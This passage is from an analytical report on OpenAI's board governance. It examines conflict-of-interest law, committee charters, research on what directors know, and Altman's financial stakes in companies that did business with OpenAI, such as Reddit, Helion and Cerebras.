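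Late discovery weakens the law further. Unless someone has given the attorney general written notice of the deal, directors and officers have three years from the date of the transaction to sue, and only the attorney general has longer, at ten years. An executive who hides a stake for three years may therefore escape a suit by the directors she misled.

Former directors are in an even weaker position. In *Turner v. Victoria*, the California Supreme Court held that a charity's director who sues over self-dealing can continue the case after losing the seat (Guerrero, 2023). But the director must sue while still in office, so one who learns of a deal only after leaving will probably be too late to sue. Fortune (2025) reported that a judge ruled Musk and Zilis had no standing to bring a self-dealing complaint against OpenAI because neither was still involved with the organisation.

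Delaware's rule, section 144 of its General Corporation Law, covers officers as well as directors, so it would apply to a president without a board seat. But it is looser in that it lets a committee approve the deal, provided that the disinterested members know the important facts and act in good faith. Delaware kept this option when it rewrote the section in March 2025. The committee's approval may protect a deal from legal challenge even if the rest of the board is told nothing.

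### Committee charters, powers and reporting lines

Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee or create one that only studies a subject and gives advice. Only a committee's charter shows whether it can, for example, block contracts or just discuss strategy twice a year.

The NYSE's current rules (2026) require boards to have committees for nominations and governance, executive pay, and audit. All committee members must be independent, and each committee must publish its charter. The nominating committee drafts the board's governance guidelines. The rules do not require a committee for mission, strategy or product safety, so OpenAI could not have copied a Mission and Strategy committee from them.

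The audit committee has the strongest rights to information. It needs at least three members and must regularly meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditors. The NYSE says separate meetings may bring up problems that joint ones do not. Listed companies must also have an internal audit function, which checks management's controls and reports to the committee. OpenAI has not said whether its audit committee has an internal audit function to draw on. Without one, the committee would depend largely on what executives choose to tell it.

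The NYSE requires the audit committee to report regularly to the full board, mainly on accounts, legal compliance and the auditors' work. A charter could satisfy that rule without requiring the committee to report each conflict it reviews.

A director can be independent, which describes their general relationship with the company, without being disinterested in a particular deal. Under the NYSE's fixed tests, a director who works for a supplier that receives large payments from the company does not count as independent. The tests do not automatically rule out a director who owns shares in that supplier, so the board must judge that case itself. OpenAI says that only independent directors sit on its audit committee, but a member could still have a stake in a deal under review.

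### The duty to keep the board informed

Under Delaware law, directors must also try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting information to them. The state's Court of Chancery described this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a health-care company that had paid some $250 million after government investigations, and Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the principle ten years later. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

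*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how this applies to a company's central risk. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no rule requiring management to pass on safety reports. Managers had received worrying test results, but nothing in the board minutes indicated that the directors had heard about them.

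Blue Bell replied that it followed food-safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because those arrangements belonged to management, and the directors needed their own system for monitoring a risk that the court called "mission critical". The ruling came before any trial, so it did not find the directors liable.

The same distinction helps in judging the March 2024 measures, because OpenAI's staff could test models carefully without directors receiving the results. A board-level system would need a fixed place on the agenda, a named person who reports, and a rule about which findings management must pass on.

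It is less clear whether a court would hold the OpenAI nonprofit's directors to this duty. Delaware applies much of the same law to charities, and safety is at least as central to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone as food safety was to Blue Bell's ice cream business. But *Caremark* claims usually come from shareholders suing on a company's behalf, and the nonprofit has no shareholders, so the attorney general is the most likely outsider to act. Shareholders in OpenAI's for-profit company could in principle bring such a claim against that company's own board.

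Successful claims have mostly involved companies that broke the law, while much of the risk from an AI model comes from legal conduct. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim about a huge cyberattack on customers of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law. A director who never asked about a legal but dangerous model might avoid liability for the same reason. Breaching the duty also requires bad faith, so even a weak reporting system will often be enough to avoid liability.

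Two proposals, neither of which is law, would close part of this gap. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that courts should examine whether AI companies' boards follow a process that matches the stakes, much as they already do when a board sells a company. A legal requirement would guarantee that a safety committee exists, but the committee's charter would still determine what information it receives. Court review would probably do more to inform directors, because a board that expects a judge to read its minutes has a reason to ask for evidence before it votes.

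### David Schizer's testimony on customary practice

Custom can require more than the law does. The most direct evidence is the testimony that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave for Musk on 7 May 2026. Schizer had studied nonprofit governance and run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described events he expected to prove, and Schizer, who had not investigated what happened at OpenAI, said what they would mean if true. On that basis, The Mendocino Voice reported, Schizer testified that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several key areas, including the sharing of information. He said it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information, and he described AI safety as a core part of OpenAI's mission.

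He also criticised Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring. In his view, the nonprofit gave up significant value both times without properly assessing what it got in return. Directors cannot tell whether a deal is fair if they have no valuation.

Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, his usual consulting rate, and he estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. That is a reason for caution, but OpenAI's side also paid its expert Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, $1,750 an hour, according to AIChief.

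On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know a nonprofit board's responsibilities. His answer is good on whether a chief executive should tell directors the truth, but weaker on whether a new version of an existing model needs a fresh safety review. Jackson also pointed to the nonprofit's estimated $200 billion stake in the business and asked whether it could not afford any part of its mission. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job. None of these reported exchanges challenged his view of what a chief executive owes the board.

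OpenAI's own experts were there mainly to answer other points. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists their planned subjects: Hemel on nonprofits' dealings with for-profit affiliates, Peter Frumkin of Oxford on the wider trend towards mixed structures, and John Coates of Harvard on governance and the structure of deals. Coates was due to respond on those subjects, so he may have disputed some of Schizer's views. Musk tried to exclude overlapping expert testimony, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) refused. Hemel told the jury that it is "very much the norm" for large nonprofits to have for-profit affiliates, which supports OpenAI's structure but doesn't show that information moved through it.

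Schizer's principle is hard to dispute, but it is so general that almost any set of guidelines could repeat it. It does not specify how many days before a launch management should inform the board, or who should speak up when a model's review has been skipped.

### Clauses that would make a difference

If OpenAI's texts only give directors access to management, require people to disclose conflicts and provide a charter for each committee, they mostly restate ordinary law and practice. These clauses would be better evidence of a real change:

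- Management must tell the board about every new product or model a fixed number of days before release, including those it considers minor.
- The people who review a model's safety report to directors themselves, and must tell them when a release has skipped a review or gone ahead against advice.
- The conflict policy covers senior executives and contracts throughout the group, including the for-profit companies. The IRS sample already has an optional clause like this for hospitals, under which an interest in one part of a health-care system counts for all of it.
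- Directors and executives list their holdings, report changes within days, and have someone outside the chief executive's control check the list against suppliers and bidders.
- Any contract with a company in which an executive has a stake goes to the board before anyone signs it, even if management could normally approve a contract of that size.
- A committee that reviews a conflict reports the stake, the alternatives and its decision to all disinterested directors.
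- The board records every exception to these rules, with the reason and the name of the person who asked for it.

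## Research on how well directors are informed at other companies

For about two decades, economists have studied what directors know, mostly at US listed companies. They can rarely observe what executives tell their boards, so they build models or look for evidence in share prices and directors' own trades. Their work suggests that making a board more independent does little good if its members still get their facts from the chief executive, and can even leave them knowing less.

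### Why a chief executive might tell directors less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), published in the Journal of Finance in 2007, presents a mathematical model of a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors her. Monitoring here means overruling her choice of project when the directors prefer another. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and it depends on her for information. If she shares what she knows, she gets better advice, but the directors also become more likely to overrule her.

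First, the chief executive learns which projects are worth considering and decides whether to tell the board. Directors then investigate and choose how hard to monitor. They find the best project if they know which ones to consider, and otherwise learn nothing useful. Finally, either the board imposes its choice or the chief executive keeps control and listens to its advice. She cares about the company's value, but she tends to favour her own projects and values control for its own sake.

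She shares her information if:

*gain from better advice ≥ rise in the chance that the board overrules her × (value of control − gain from a better-informed board decision)*

The last term is there because, if directors are going to overrule her, she would rather they knew what they were doing.

In an illustration with invented figures, good advice is worth $3 million to a CEO and control is worth $22 million. If the board overrules her, she loses the $22 million, but its decision is worth $2 million more to her when the board has the facts, so her net loss is then $20 million. In the model, a board that is twice as independent is twice as likely to intervene, whether or not it is informed.

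| | Friendlier board | Stricter board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it overrules her if she says nothing | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that it overrules her if she shares | 20% | 40% |
| Cost to her of sharing | 10% × $20 million = $2 million | 20% × $20 million = $4 million |
| Gain from advice | $3 million | $3 million |
| Her choice | She shares | She says nothing |
| Resulting chance of intervention | 20%, with the facts | 20%, without them |

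In Adams and Ferreira's model, a stricter board intervenes no more often than a friendlier one, and it intervenes without knowing the facts. They conclude that shareholders sometimes do better with a friendlier board. That gives some support to Altman's insistence in November 2023 on a board that "would work with me". But in the model the owners decide how friendly the board should be, while at OpenAI the chief executive helped set those terms.

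The conclusion changes if directors have another source of information. If a safety reviewer tells the stricter board the same facts 70% of the time, the board overrules the chief executive 34% of the time on average, usually with good information, even if she tells it nothing. Adams and Ferreira make a similar point about the rules that followed Enron's collapse, which require executives to certify their companies' accounts. They argue that adding independent directors is not enough unless the board also gets better access to information.

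An expected penalty of more than $1 million for silence would also persuade her to speak, since that is all she gains in the example by keeping quiet. The model leaves out such penalties because directors often don't know what information they need, so they can't tell whether she has withheld any. Leaving them out is reasonable for a vague worry about a safety test, but much less so for a product launch, because directors will know on the day of release whether anyone told them in advance. A rule requiring notice of every launch is therefore fairly easy to enforce.

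Another option is to separate advising from supervising, as Germany does with a management board and a supervisory board. In the model, the chief executive then always confides in her advisers, because they cannot overrule her. She still hides information from the supervisors if she values control highly enough. The arrangement works only if the advisers don't pass on what she tells them.

Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can act somewhat like a supervisory board. In principle, OpenAI's Mission and Strategy committee could advise executives while its audit committee monitors them. But the members of both committees sit on the same board, so an executive would have to assume that anything told to one committee might reach the other. It would also be odd for OpenAI to stop the committees from sharing information, given that its former directors complained of hearing too little.

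Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be difficult to test how much information managers actually share. Their model also treats the board as a single person, whereas Adams (2009) found in a large survey that directors differ in how they see their roles as advisers and monitors. The model is best used to work out which rules might backfire, not to predict what a particular chief executive will do.

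### Outside directors at companies that are hard to understand

Companies choose their own directors, which makes it hard to measure what those directors achieve. For example, a company in trouble may add outsiders to its board, and the outsiders will appear to have caused the trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas avoided this problem in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010) by studying companies that had to add outsiders because the rules changed. After Enron, US law required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges required independent majorities on boards.

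Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas compared companies that did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000 with those that already did, and tracked both groups' performance until 2005. Their 2007 draft drew on 2,897 companies, and 36% of those in its comparison did not comply in 2000. These companies raised their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the others, or roughly one seat on a board of ten.

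To estimate how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, they used stock analysts' forecasts of its earnings. They treated a company as opaque if few analysts followed it, if the analysts disagreed with each other, or if their forecasts turned out to be wrong. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, reports the published results for an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of outside directors:

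| Measure of performance | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3 points higher | 1.7 points lower |
| Tobin's q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the company's assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8 points higher | 2.4 points lower |

Outside directors made no clear difference on average across all companies, because the gains and losses cancelled out. This may explain why earlier researchers found so little. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size, since the estimates for return on assets and Tobin's q were about twice as large in the 2007 draft.

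OpenAI looks more like the companies in the right-hand column, because few outsiders can judge what its next model will do. But analysts' forecasts are a poor guide to what directors can find out. As Tung points out, directors can see far more than analysts can, so they may understand a company well even when investors don't. Managers also influence how opaque their companies are, such as by deciding how much guidance to give analysts.

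In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) examined 1,849 companies around reforms that forced some of them to add independent directors. Those companies typically raised their share of independent directors by 18 percentage points, and their information asymmetry fell by about 6%. The researchers measured this asymmetry from the gap between the prices at which traders buy and sell a share, which widens when traders fear that someone else knows more. Managers also published forecasts more often.

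This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a stricter board is told less. It seems that independent directors can demand more openness, or that managers offer it to attract them. Some companies became more transparent before they met the new rule and some afterwards, so both may have happened. But where managers were likely to be entrenched, their forecasts became less precise after the reform. Armstrong and colleagues judged entrenchment partly by how many of the independent directors had joined during the current chief executive's tenure. By that measure, most boards become easier for a successful chief executive to resist the longer he or she stays.

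The study measured companies' public disclosures and did not cover what managers told directors privately. A company could publish more forecasts without its board learning about a skipped safety review.

Formally independent directors may also press less hard for information than their status suggests. Tung describes research by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim on ties between independent directors and chief executives, such as a shared university, home region or industry, at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. Among companies with fully independent audit committees, chief executives received bonuses about $734,000 larger when at least one committee member had such ties. The average bonus was $2.6 million. Several of OpenAI's directors in March 2024 had run technology companies, as Altman had. Hwang and Kim counted a shared industry as a tie, but it also helps directors understand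 what they hear.

### Committees made up only of outsiders

When a board delegates work to a few directors, the others may learn less about it. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin found in *Death by committee?* (2021) that committees made up entirely of outside directors accounted for 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010. They concluded that granting formal authority to these committees can impair both communication and decisions.

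Their explanation starts with the difference between the right to decide and influence over the decision. An executive who is a full member of a committee has a vote, so she has good reason to tell the others what she knows. If she attends only by invitation, she can influence the outcome only through what she chooses to reveal, so she withholds or slants information to keep some control.

To test this, Adams and colleagues studied outside directors' purchases of shares in their own companies. Other investors usually treat such a purchase as a sign that the director knows good news about the company. The market reacted less to these purchases, and the shares performed worse over the following months, when outsider-only committees held a larger proportion of meetings. This suggests that the directors knew less, but the evidence is indirect, since a director may also buy shares simply to show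 confidence.

Companies that relied more on these committees also seem to have made worse decisions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the committees' share of meetings (a fairly ordinary difference between companies) went with a 0.72% weaker market reaction when a company announced an acquisition. An increase as large as the one around the post-Enron reforms went with a 2.49% fall in Tobin's q, but only a 0.45% fall when the researchers measured delegation by the committees' stated responsibilities instead of their meetings. The researchers caution against basing policy directly on these results, and note that the reforms may still have prevented some corporate failures.

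Other research on US companies suggests that having too few insiders can also leave a board less informed. Return on assets was 0.78 percentage points lower at companies whose chief executive was the only employee on the board. One possible reason is that their directors no longer heard regularly from other senior executives. OpenAI's board took this form in March 2024, with Altman as its only insider.

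None of this justifies putting Altman on the audit committee, which reviews his outside interests. An executive does more harm by voting on his own conflict than by withholding information from a committee. The committee would do better to question other managers and staff directly.

### Risk committees required by law

Banks offer the closest large-scale comparison to a board committee on AI safety. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Dodd-Frank Act required every publicly traded US bank with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of board members. Banks had until July 2015 to comply, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Most of the covered banks already had a committee (Stulz, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, 2021), so researchers can compare banks that formed one voluntarily with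 banks that did so because the law required it.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks did not become less risky after the law forced them to create a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially if its members had more expertise in risk. In interviews, the researchers found that the committees actively monitored management rather than simply approving its proposals, but that tasks required by regulators limited this monitoring. A separate study, described in *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, 2023), found that requiring banks to have both a risk committee and a chief risk officer had no effect on their risk.

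However, another analysis of the same law found that the new committees did reduce risk, and reduced it more when they had more members, met more often and were more independent. The banks that set up committees voluntarily had a better record, but this may be because the committees made them safer or because cautious banks were more likely to want one.

OpenAI also acted voluntarily, since no law required it to create its March 2024 committees. But it announced them soon after a public crisis, when doing nothing would have looked bad. It may therefore be more like a bank facing a legal deadline than a company that acted out of caution.

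The finding about expertise is probably the most useful for OpenAI. It seems to conflict with Duchin and colleagues' finding that directors' expertise had no significant effect on performance. But they counted general credentials, such as financial expertise, a university post or an executive job elsewhere, whereas the bank study looked at knowledge of the risk the committee oversees. A retired finance chief might be a capable director of an AI company and still not notice that a test of a model's hacking ability was too easy.

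### Proposals for AI companies

Law professors Fan and Nguyen base their case for a mandatory safety committee on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which all wrote a public purpose into unusual corporate structures. They ask whether such companies neglect ordinary governance and whether the structures achieve their stated aims. They describe the structures as full of conflicts and want legislation to address the safety concerns that led companies to invent these structures.

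Unlike OpenAI's voluntary measures, a legal requirement would prevent a board from quietly abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. It would also apply to companies whose leaders would never create one voluntarily. However, the evidence from banks suggests that requiring a committee to exist may achieve little by itself. A law would probably do more if it also required some members to understand AI safety and gave the committee a right to hear from technical staff. Lawmakers would still have to avoid giving the committee so many compliance tasks that it had no time to ask its own questions.

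A committee also needs people to gather facts for it. One option is an internal audit department like those the New York Stock Exchange requires. In Adams and Ferreira's model, such a department would reduce the chance that only the chief executive knows something. Even without being able to judge how dangerous a model is, internal auditors at an AI company could check whether every release had gone through its required safety review, compare the dates, and list any exceptions.

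Internal auditors may soften their findings if executives set the auditors' pay and promotions. They also tend to examine what has already happened. Directors might have learned from an audit a month after the release of GPT-4 Turbo whether anyone had skipped a required review, but too late to stop the launch.

### How far the results apply to OpenAI

Most of these studies measure a board's performance by profits or share prices. If the OpenAI nonprofit's directors delayed a profitable model because it was unsafe, they would be serving the nonprofit's mission, but the lost profit would count against them in a study like that of Duchin and colleagues. That study's finding that outside directors hurt financial performance at opaque companies therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI would be safer with a board full of executives. Those executives would understand safety tests better, but they would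 also have more reason to want the model released.

Adams and Ferreira's model also depends on shareholders, who choose the board. If shareholders choose a friendly board, Adams and Ferreira expect other checks, such as the threat of a takeover, to make up for it. A friendly board is riskier at OpenAI than at a listed company, because nobody can buy the OpenAI nonprofit and replace its directors, and the attorneys general who supervise it don't follow the company's decisions from week to week as a large investor might.

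In the model, a chief executive also shares less information when her aims are further from the board's. Directors slant their advice to steer her towards what they want, so she learns less from them as the gap widens. A wider gap also gives an informed board more reason to overrule her. At an ordinary company, directors and executives agree that profit matters. OpenAI's nonprofit board exists partly to refuse profitable things, so the gap may be wider and the chief executive's reasons to keep quiet stronger. The actual gap depends on how much OpenAI's executives themselves care about the mission, which can't be worked out from a model.

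The difficulty of the technology matters more for some facts than for others. Any director can understand that a product will launch on Tuesday or that an executive owns 10% of a supplier. A clear duty to report and a second source should be enough for such facts, even at a company that looks opaque to the stock market. Safety results are harder to judge, because a director may read every page of a test report and still not know whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model misbehave. A board without the expertise to judge this would need someone independent of management to explain the report.

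## OpenAI's deals with companies in which its leaders hold stakes

OpenAI's deals with companies that its leaders partly own are a fair test of its conflict-of-interest policy, because directors can easily understand the conflict when an executive owns shares in a supplier. Altman says he disclosed his interests and stayed out of the final decisions, and no public evidence contradicts him about the votes. But he proposed some of the deals and helped negotiate one. In at least one case, his own employees had to judge a proposal that could have made him billions of dollars on paper. The policy seems to have worked better at keeping him out of the votes than at giving directors an assessment of the deals from someone independent of him.

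### Altman's stakes in nine companies

On 12 May 2026, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists his largest stakes at the end of 2025 as $1.7 billion in Helion (nuclear fusion), $633 million in Stripe (financial software) and $258 million in Retro Biosciences (drugs against ageing), about $2.6 billion in total. His stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, and he had already sold his shares in the discussion site Reddit. The other four companies were Lattice (staff management software), Humane (AI devices), Formation Bio (drug development) and Software Applications (AI software).

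The list doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid any of these companies. Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. With a portfolio that large, some overlap with OpenAI's suppliers and customers was almost inevitable. Stripe, for example, might well have worked with OpenAI whoever its shareholders were.

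Altman's pay makes the overlap more important. He has no direct shares in OpenAI and his 2024 salary was $66,000, so he loses very little personally if OpenAI strikes a bad bargain, though people often cite his pay as a sign that he isn't in it for the money. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100, Altman would gain about $30 on paper, because he owns roughly a third of Helion. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that Brockman disclosed in court a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion. That is about 3.5% of the company at its reported valuation of $850 billion, so the same overpayment would cost him about $3.50, before counting any Helion shares of his own.

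Directors would also need to ask about indirect holdings. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew reported that, under cross-examination, he acknowledged an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. He has also pledged start-up shares to JPMorgan as security for a credit line, which he uses to make further investments. A fall in the value of those shares could therefore hurt him sooner than an ordinary shareholder. A disclosure form that covered only the shares he owned in his own name would not reveal the indirect stake or the pledge.

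It isn't clear how much of this the directors knew when they fired Altman. In a letter to him, the House Oversight Committee quoted the Journal's finding that directors were troubled by how "little they knew" about his investments. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts. The two accounts may partly concern different holdings, because the old board knew about Helion but may never have seen a list of the smaller stakes.

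Charities report business with insiders on Schedule L of their tax returns, but OpenAI's nonprofit would not normally include the for-profit company's contracts there. Altman's share of Helion is also just below the form's 35% threshold.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The first visible change came three weeks after the board announced the March 2024 measures, when a 29 March filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showed that Altman no longer owned or controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) noted that the fund's unusual structure had "raised eyebrows". OpenAI had marketed it much like a company's own investment arm, but Altman had raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions. The fund was investing $175 million from partners such as Microsoft, and OpenAI itself had put in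 nothing, according to NDTV.

Control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. OpenAI again said the arrangement had been temporary, Quartz reported. At the trial, Altman added that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that putting anyone else in the role would have had "adverse tax consequences", according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in The Verge. He also said he had never received money from the fund.

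This explanation is compatible with OpenAI's earlier statement that using his name was the quickest way to start. The arrangement, described as temporary, lasted about three years. Directors could have checked the explanation in 2021 by asking a tax lawyer whether it was correct and how soon the fund could move to someone else.

OpenAI says it had always planned to change the fund's ownership, so the new conflict policy may not have caused the change. The timing, however, suggests that the board's review at least sped it up. The change removed an apparent conflict of interest for Altman, but it transferred control from one individual to another. The reports describe no role for OpenAI's directors in choosing the fund's investments.

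### Reddit

OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership on 16 May 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's board announced its stronger conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI would get access to Reddit users' posts for ChatGPT and other products, and would advertise on Reddit. Reddit would build features on OpenAI's models.

The directors could learn about Altman's interest without relying on him. Reddit had just sold shares to the public, and Robison (2024) had reported in February, in *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*, that Altman owned 8.7% of the company and was its third-largest shareholder. OpenAI (2024) also disclosed at the bottom of the announcement that Altman was a shareholder and that the partnership "was led by OpenAI's COO and approved by its independent Board of Directors". Brad Lightcap was the chief operating officer (COO).

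OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's part in the talks with Reddit, but it came up at the trial. Molo put it to him that he had an "obvious conflict" in leading them, and Altman did not deny taking part. He testified that the board was to approve any final terms and that other people were in the room, and he called the arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal". According to GeekWire, he also said the $200 million deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter.

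Both accounts can be true, since Lightcap may have led the deal while Altman attended important meetings. But most people who read the 2024 disclosure would have assumed that Altman had stayed out of the deal, and they learned otherwise only two years later, through a lawsuit.

According to Altman, the directors knew about his stake, decided that he should join the talks anyway, and kept the final decision. This is the clearest example of directors having the important facts in time to act on them. Their decision is still open to criticism, because a negotiator influences a deal long before the board sees it, and directors who approve final terms don't usually see the offers that each side rejected along the way. The board could have asked Altman to brief Lightcap and then left the bargaining to people without Reddit shares.

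Reddit's shares rose 11% in after-hours trading on news of its deal with OpenAI. TechSpot put Altman's stake at about $750 million, so the rise was worth roughly $75 million to him on paper, more than a third of the contract's reported value. Confino (2024) reported in *Sam Altman's decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion* that the stake was worth more than $1 billion by October 2024, after strong quarterly results.

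### Helion's first power agreement

Helion is a harder case because Altman held senior roles at both companies for years. He became chairman of Helion's board in 2015, personally invested $375 million in its $500 million funding round in 2021, and remained chairman until March 2026. Helion has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity at a commercially viable cost.

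In late 2022, Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and he testified that he vouched for it as a good deal. This may be the proposal that made Zilis uneasy. OpenAI first signed an agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He also said OpenAI had never received power from Helion, and that the agreement only gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy some in the future.

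When Molo asked what his recusal meant in practice, Altman said that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This narrow definition leaves an executive free to suggest the deal, argue for it and talk to staff about it until the decision is due. Ordinary practice allows some of this, but under the tax authority's sample policy, the other directors should also look for alternatives. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's directors compared Helion with any of the many other ways to buy electricity.

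Altman also acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power while he was Helion's chairman. The conflict therefore extended beyond occasional votes, because every time he discussed OpenAI's energy needs with another supplier, he also learned about the market in which Helion hoped to compete.

Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first commercial plant, starting in 2028. Its chief executive, unlike Altman, did not own a third of Helion, so OpenAI's interest in a deal with Helion does not by itself suggest favouritism. But Microsoft was close to both OpenAI and Altman, so its contract is less independent evidence than another buyer's would have been.

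### The proposal to invest $500 million in Helion

In April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had proposed a much larger deal, in which OpenAI would invest roughly half of the approximately $1 billion Helion wanted to raise. The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. At the time, Helion was running short of cash and was behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough.

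Altman's stake in Helion would have risen from about $1.7 billion to a little over $10 billion if he kept all his shares and the new investors diluted him only slightly. His paper gain would then have been more than 15 times OpenAI's investment. He could not have turned all of that gain into cash, since Helion's shares have no open market, but he might have been able to borrow against it.

OpenAI's decision not to invest in Helion is the best public evidence that someone at the company can turn down a deal that would enrich its chief executive. The evidence is weaker because it is unclear from the reports who made the decision. The audit committee may have blocked the investment after studying Altman's stake, or the finance team may have concluded that OpenAI needed the money for computers. Staff who reviewed the proposal reportedly doubted that Helion's technology would work, so a board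 without a conflict policy might also have rejected it.

OpenAI instead obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. This is probably the March 2026 agreement that Altman said in court he knew about but did not know in detail. The right may cost OpenAI very little if Helion never builds the plants, but it can still be valuable to Helion, which has reportedly mentioned the contract to potential investors. The Journal reported that Helion was by then seeking $250 million at a $15 billion valuation. At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth around $4.5 billion.

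A conflict review could easily miss this benefit to Altman, because a cheap option to buy electricity looks fair to OpenAI.

Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. OpenAI was not a party to that deal, so a policy that covers only OpenAI's own contracts would not have required anyone to report it to the directors. They still had good reason to want to know, because an investor may find it awkward to refuse a favour to the chief executive it is negotiating with, and may expect something in return from his company.

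### Cerebras

In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity from Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips. The companies announced the deal in January 2026. Molo called it a $10 billion deal in court, but Cerebras valued it at more than $20 billion in the prospectus for its May 2026 share sale, with OpenAI due to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras equipment. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion.

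Altman had been investing in Cerebras since 2017, and court documents listed 89,373 shares in his name, according to Fahrutdinov. An exhibit valued them at $3.2 million at the end of 2025. They were worth about $16.5 million at the offering price of $185 and about $31 million at the opening price of $350. If Altman had reported the December value on a yearly form, the stake would have been worth nearly ten times the reported amount by mid-May.

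Even $31 million is small next to Altman's fortune, which Forbes puts at about $4 billion, and it probably did not drive a $20 billion contract. OpenAI badly needs chips, and Amazon's cloud business also began a partnership with Cerebras in March 2026. Gardizy and Pau reported in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* that OpenAI also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares at a set price. Both OpenAI and Altman therefore stood to gain if the contract made Cerebras more valuable.

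Altman told the court in general terms that he steps back from related-party transactions and lets the boards of the companies involved decide. The reports do not identify who evaluated the Cerebras contract or which directors approved it. This omission matters more because at least one other OpenAI leader also held Cerebras shares.

### Other leaders' interests

Brockman disclosed at the trial that he also owned shares in Cerebras, including at times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company. He owns part of Helion too. In 2017, Altman gave him a stake in Altman's family office (a private firm that manages a wealthy person's investments). The stake was worth $10 million at the time.

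Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, wrote in an email at the time that Brockman might "have a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk's lawyers used the email to argue that money had compromised Brockman's independence. When they pressed him on his loyalty to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." Brockman had many other reasons to support Altman, including a much larger stake in OpenAI. But he chaired the board until November 2023, and for at least part of that time he had a financial tie to the chief executive the board was meant to supervise. The other directors needed to know about that tie as much as about shares in a supplier.

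Adam D'Angelo's reported stake in Cerebras raises a different problem because he is one of the independent directors on whom the policy depends. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of OpenAI's restructuring published in October 2026, lists him, Altman and Brockman as personal holders of Cerebras equity but does not give the size of his stake. He may have disclosed it and recused himself, which would be the normal remedy. If he sits on the audit committee, whose members OpenAI has not named, he shared responsibility for reviewing Altman's interest in Cerebras while holding one himself.

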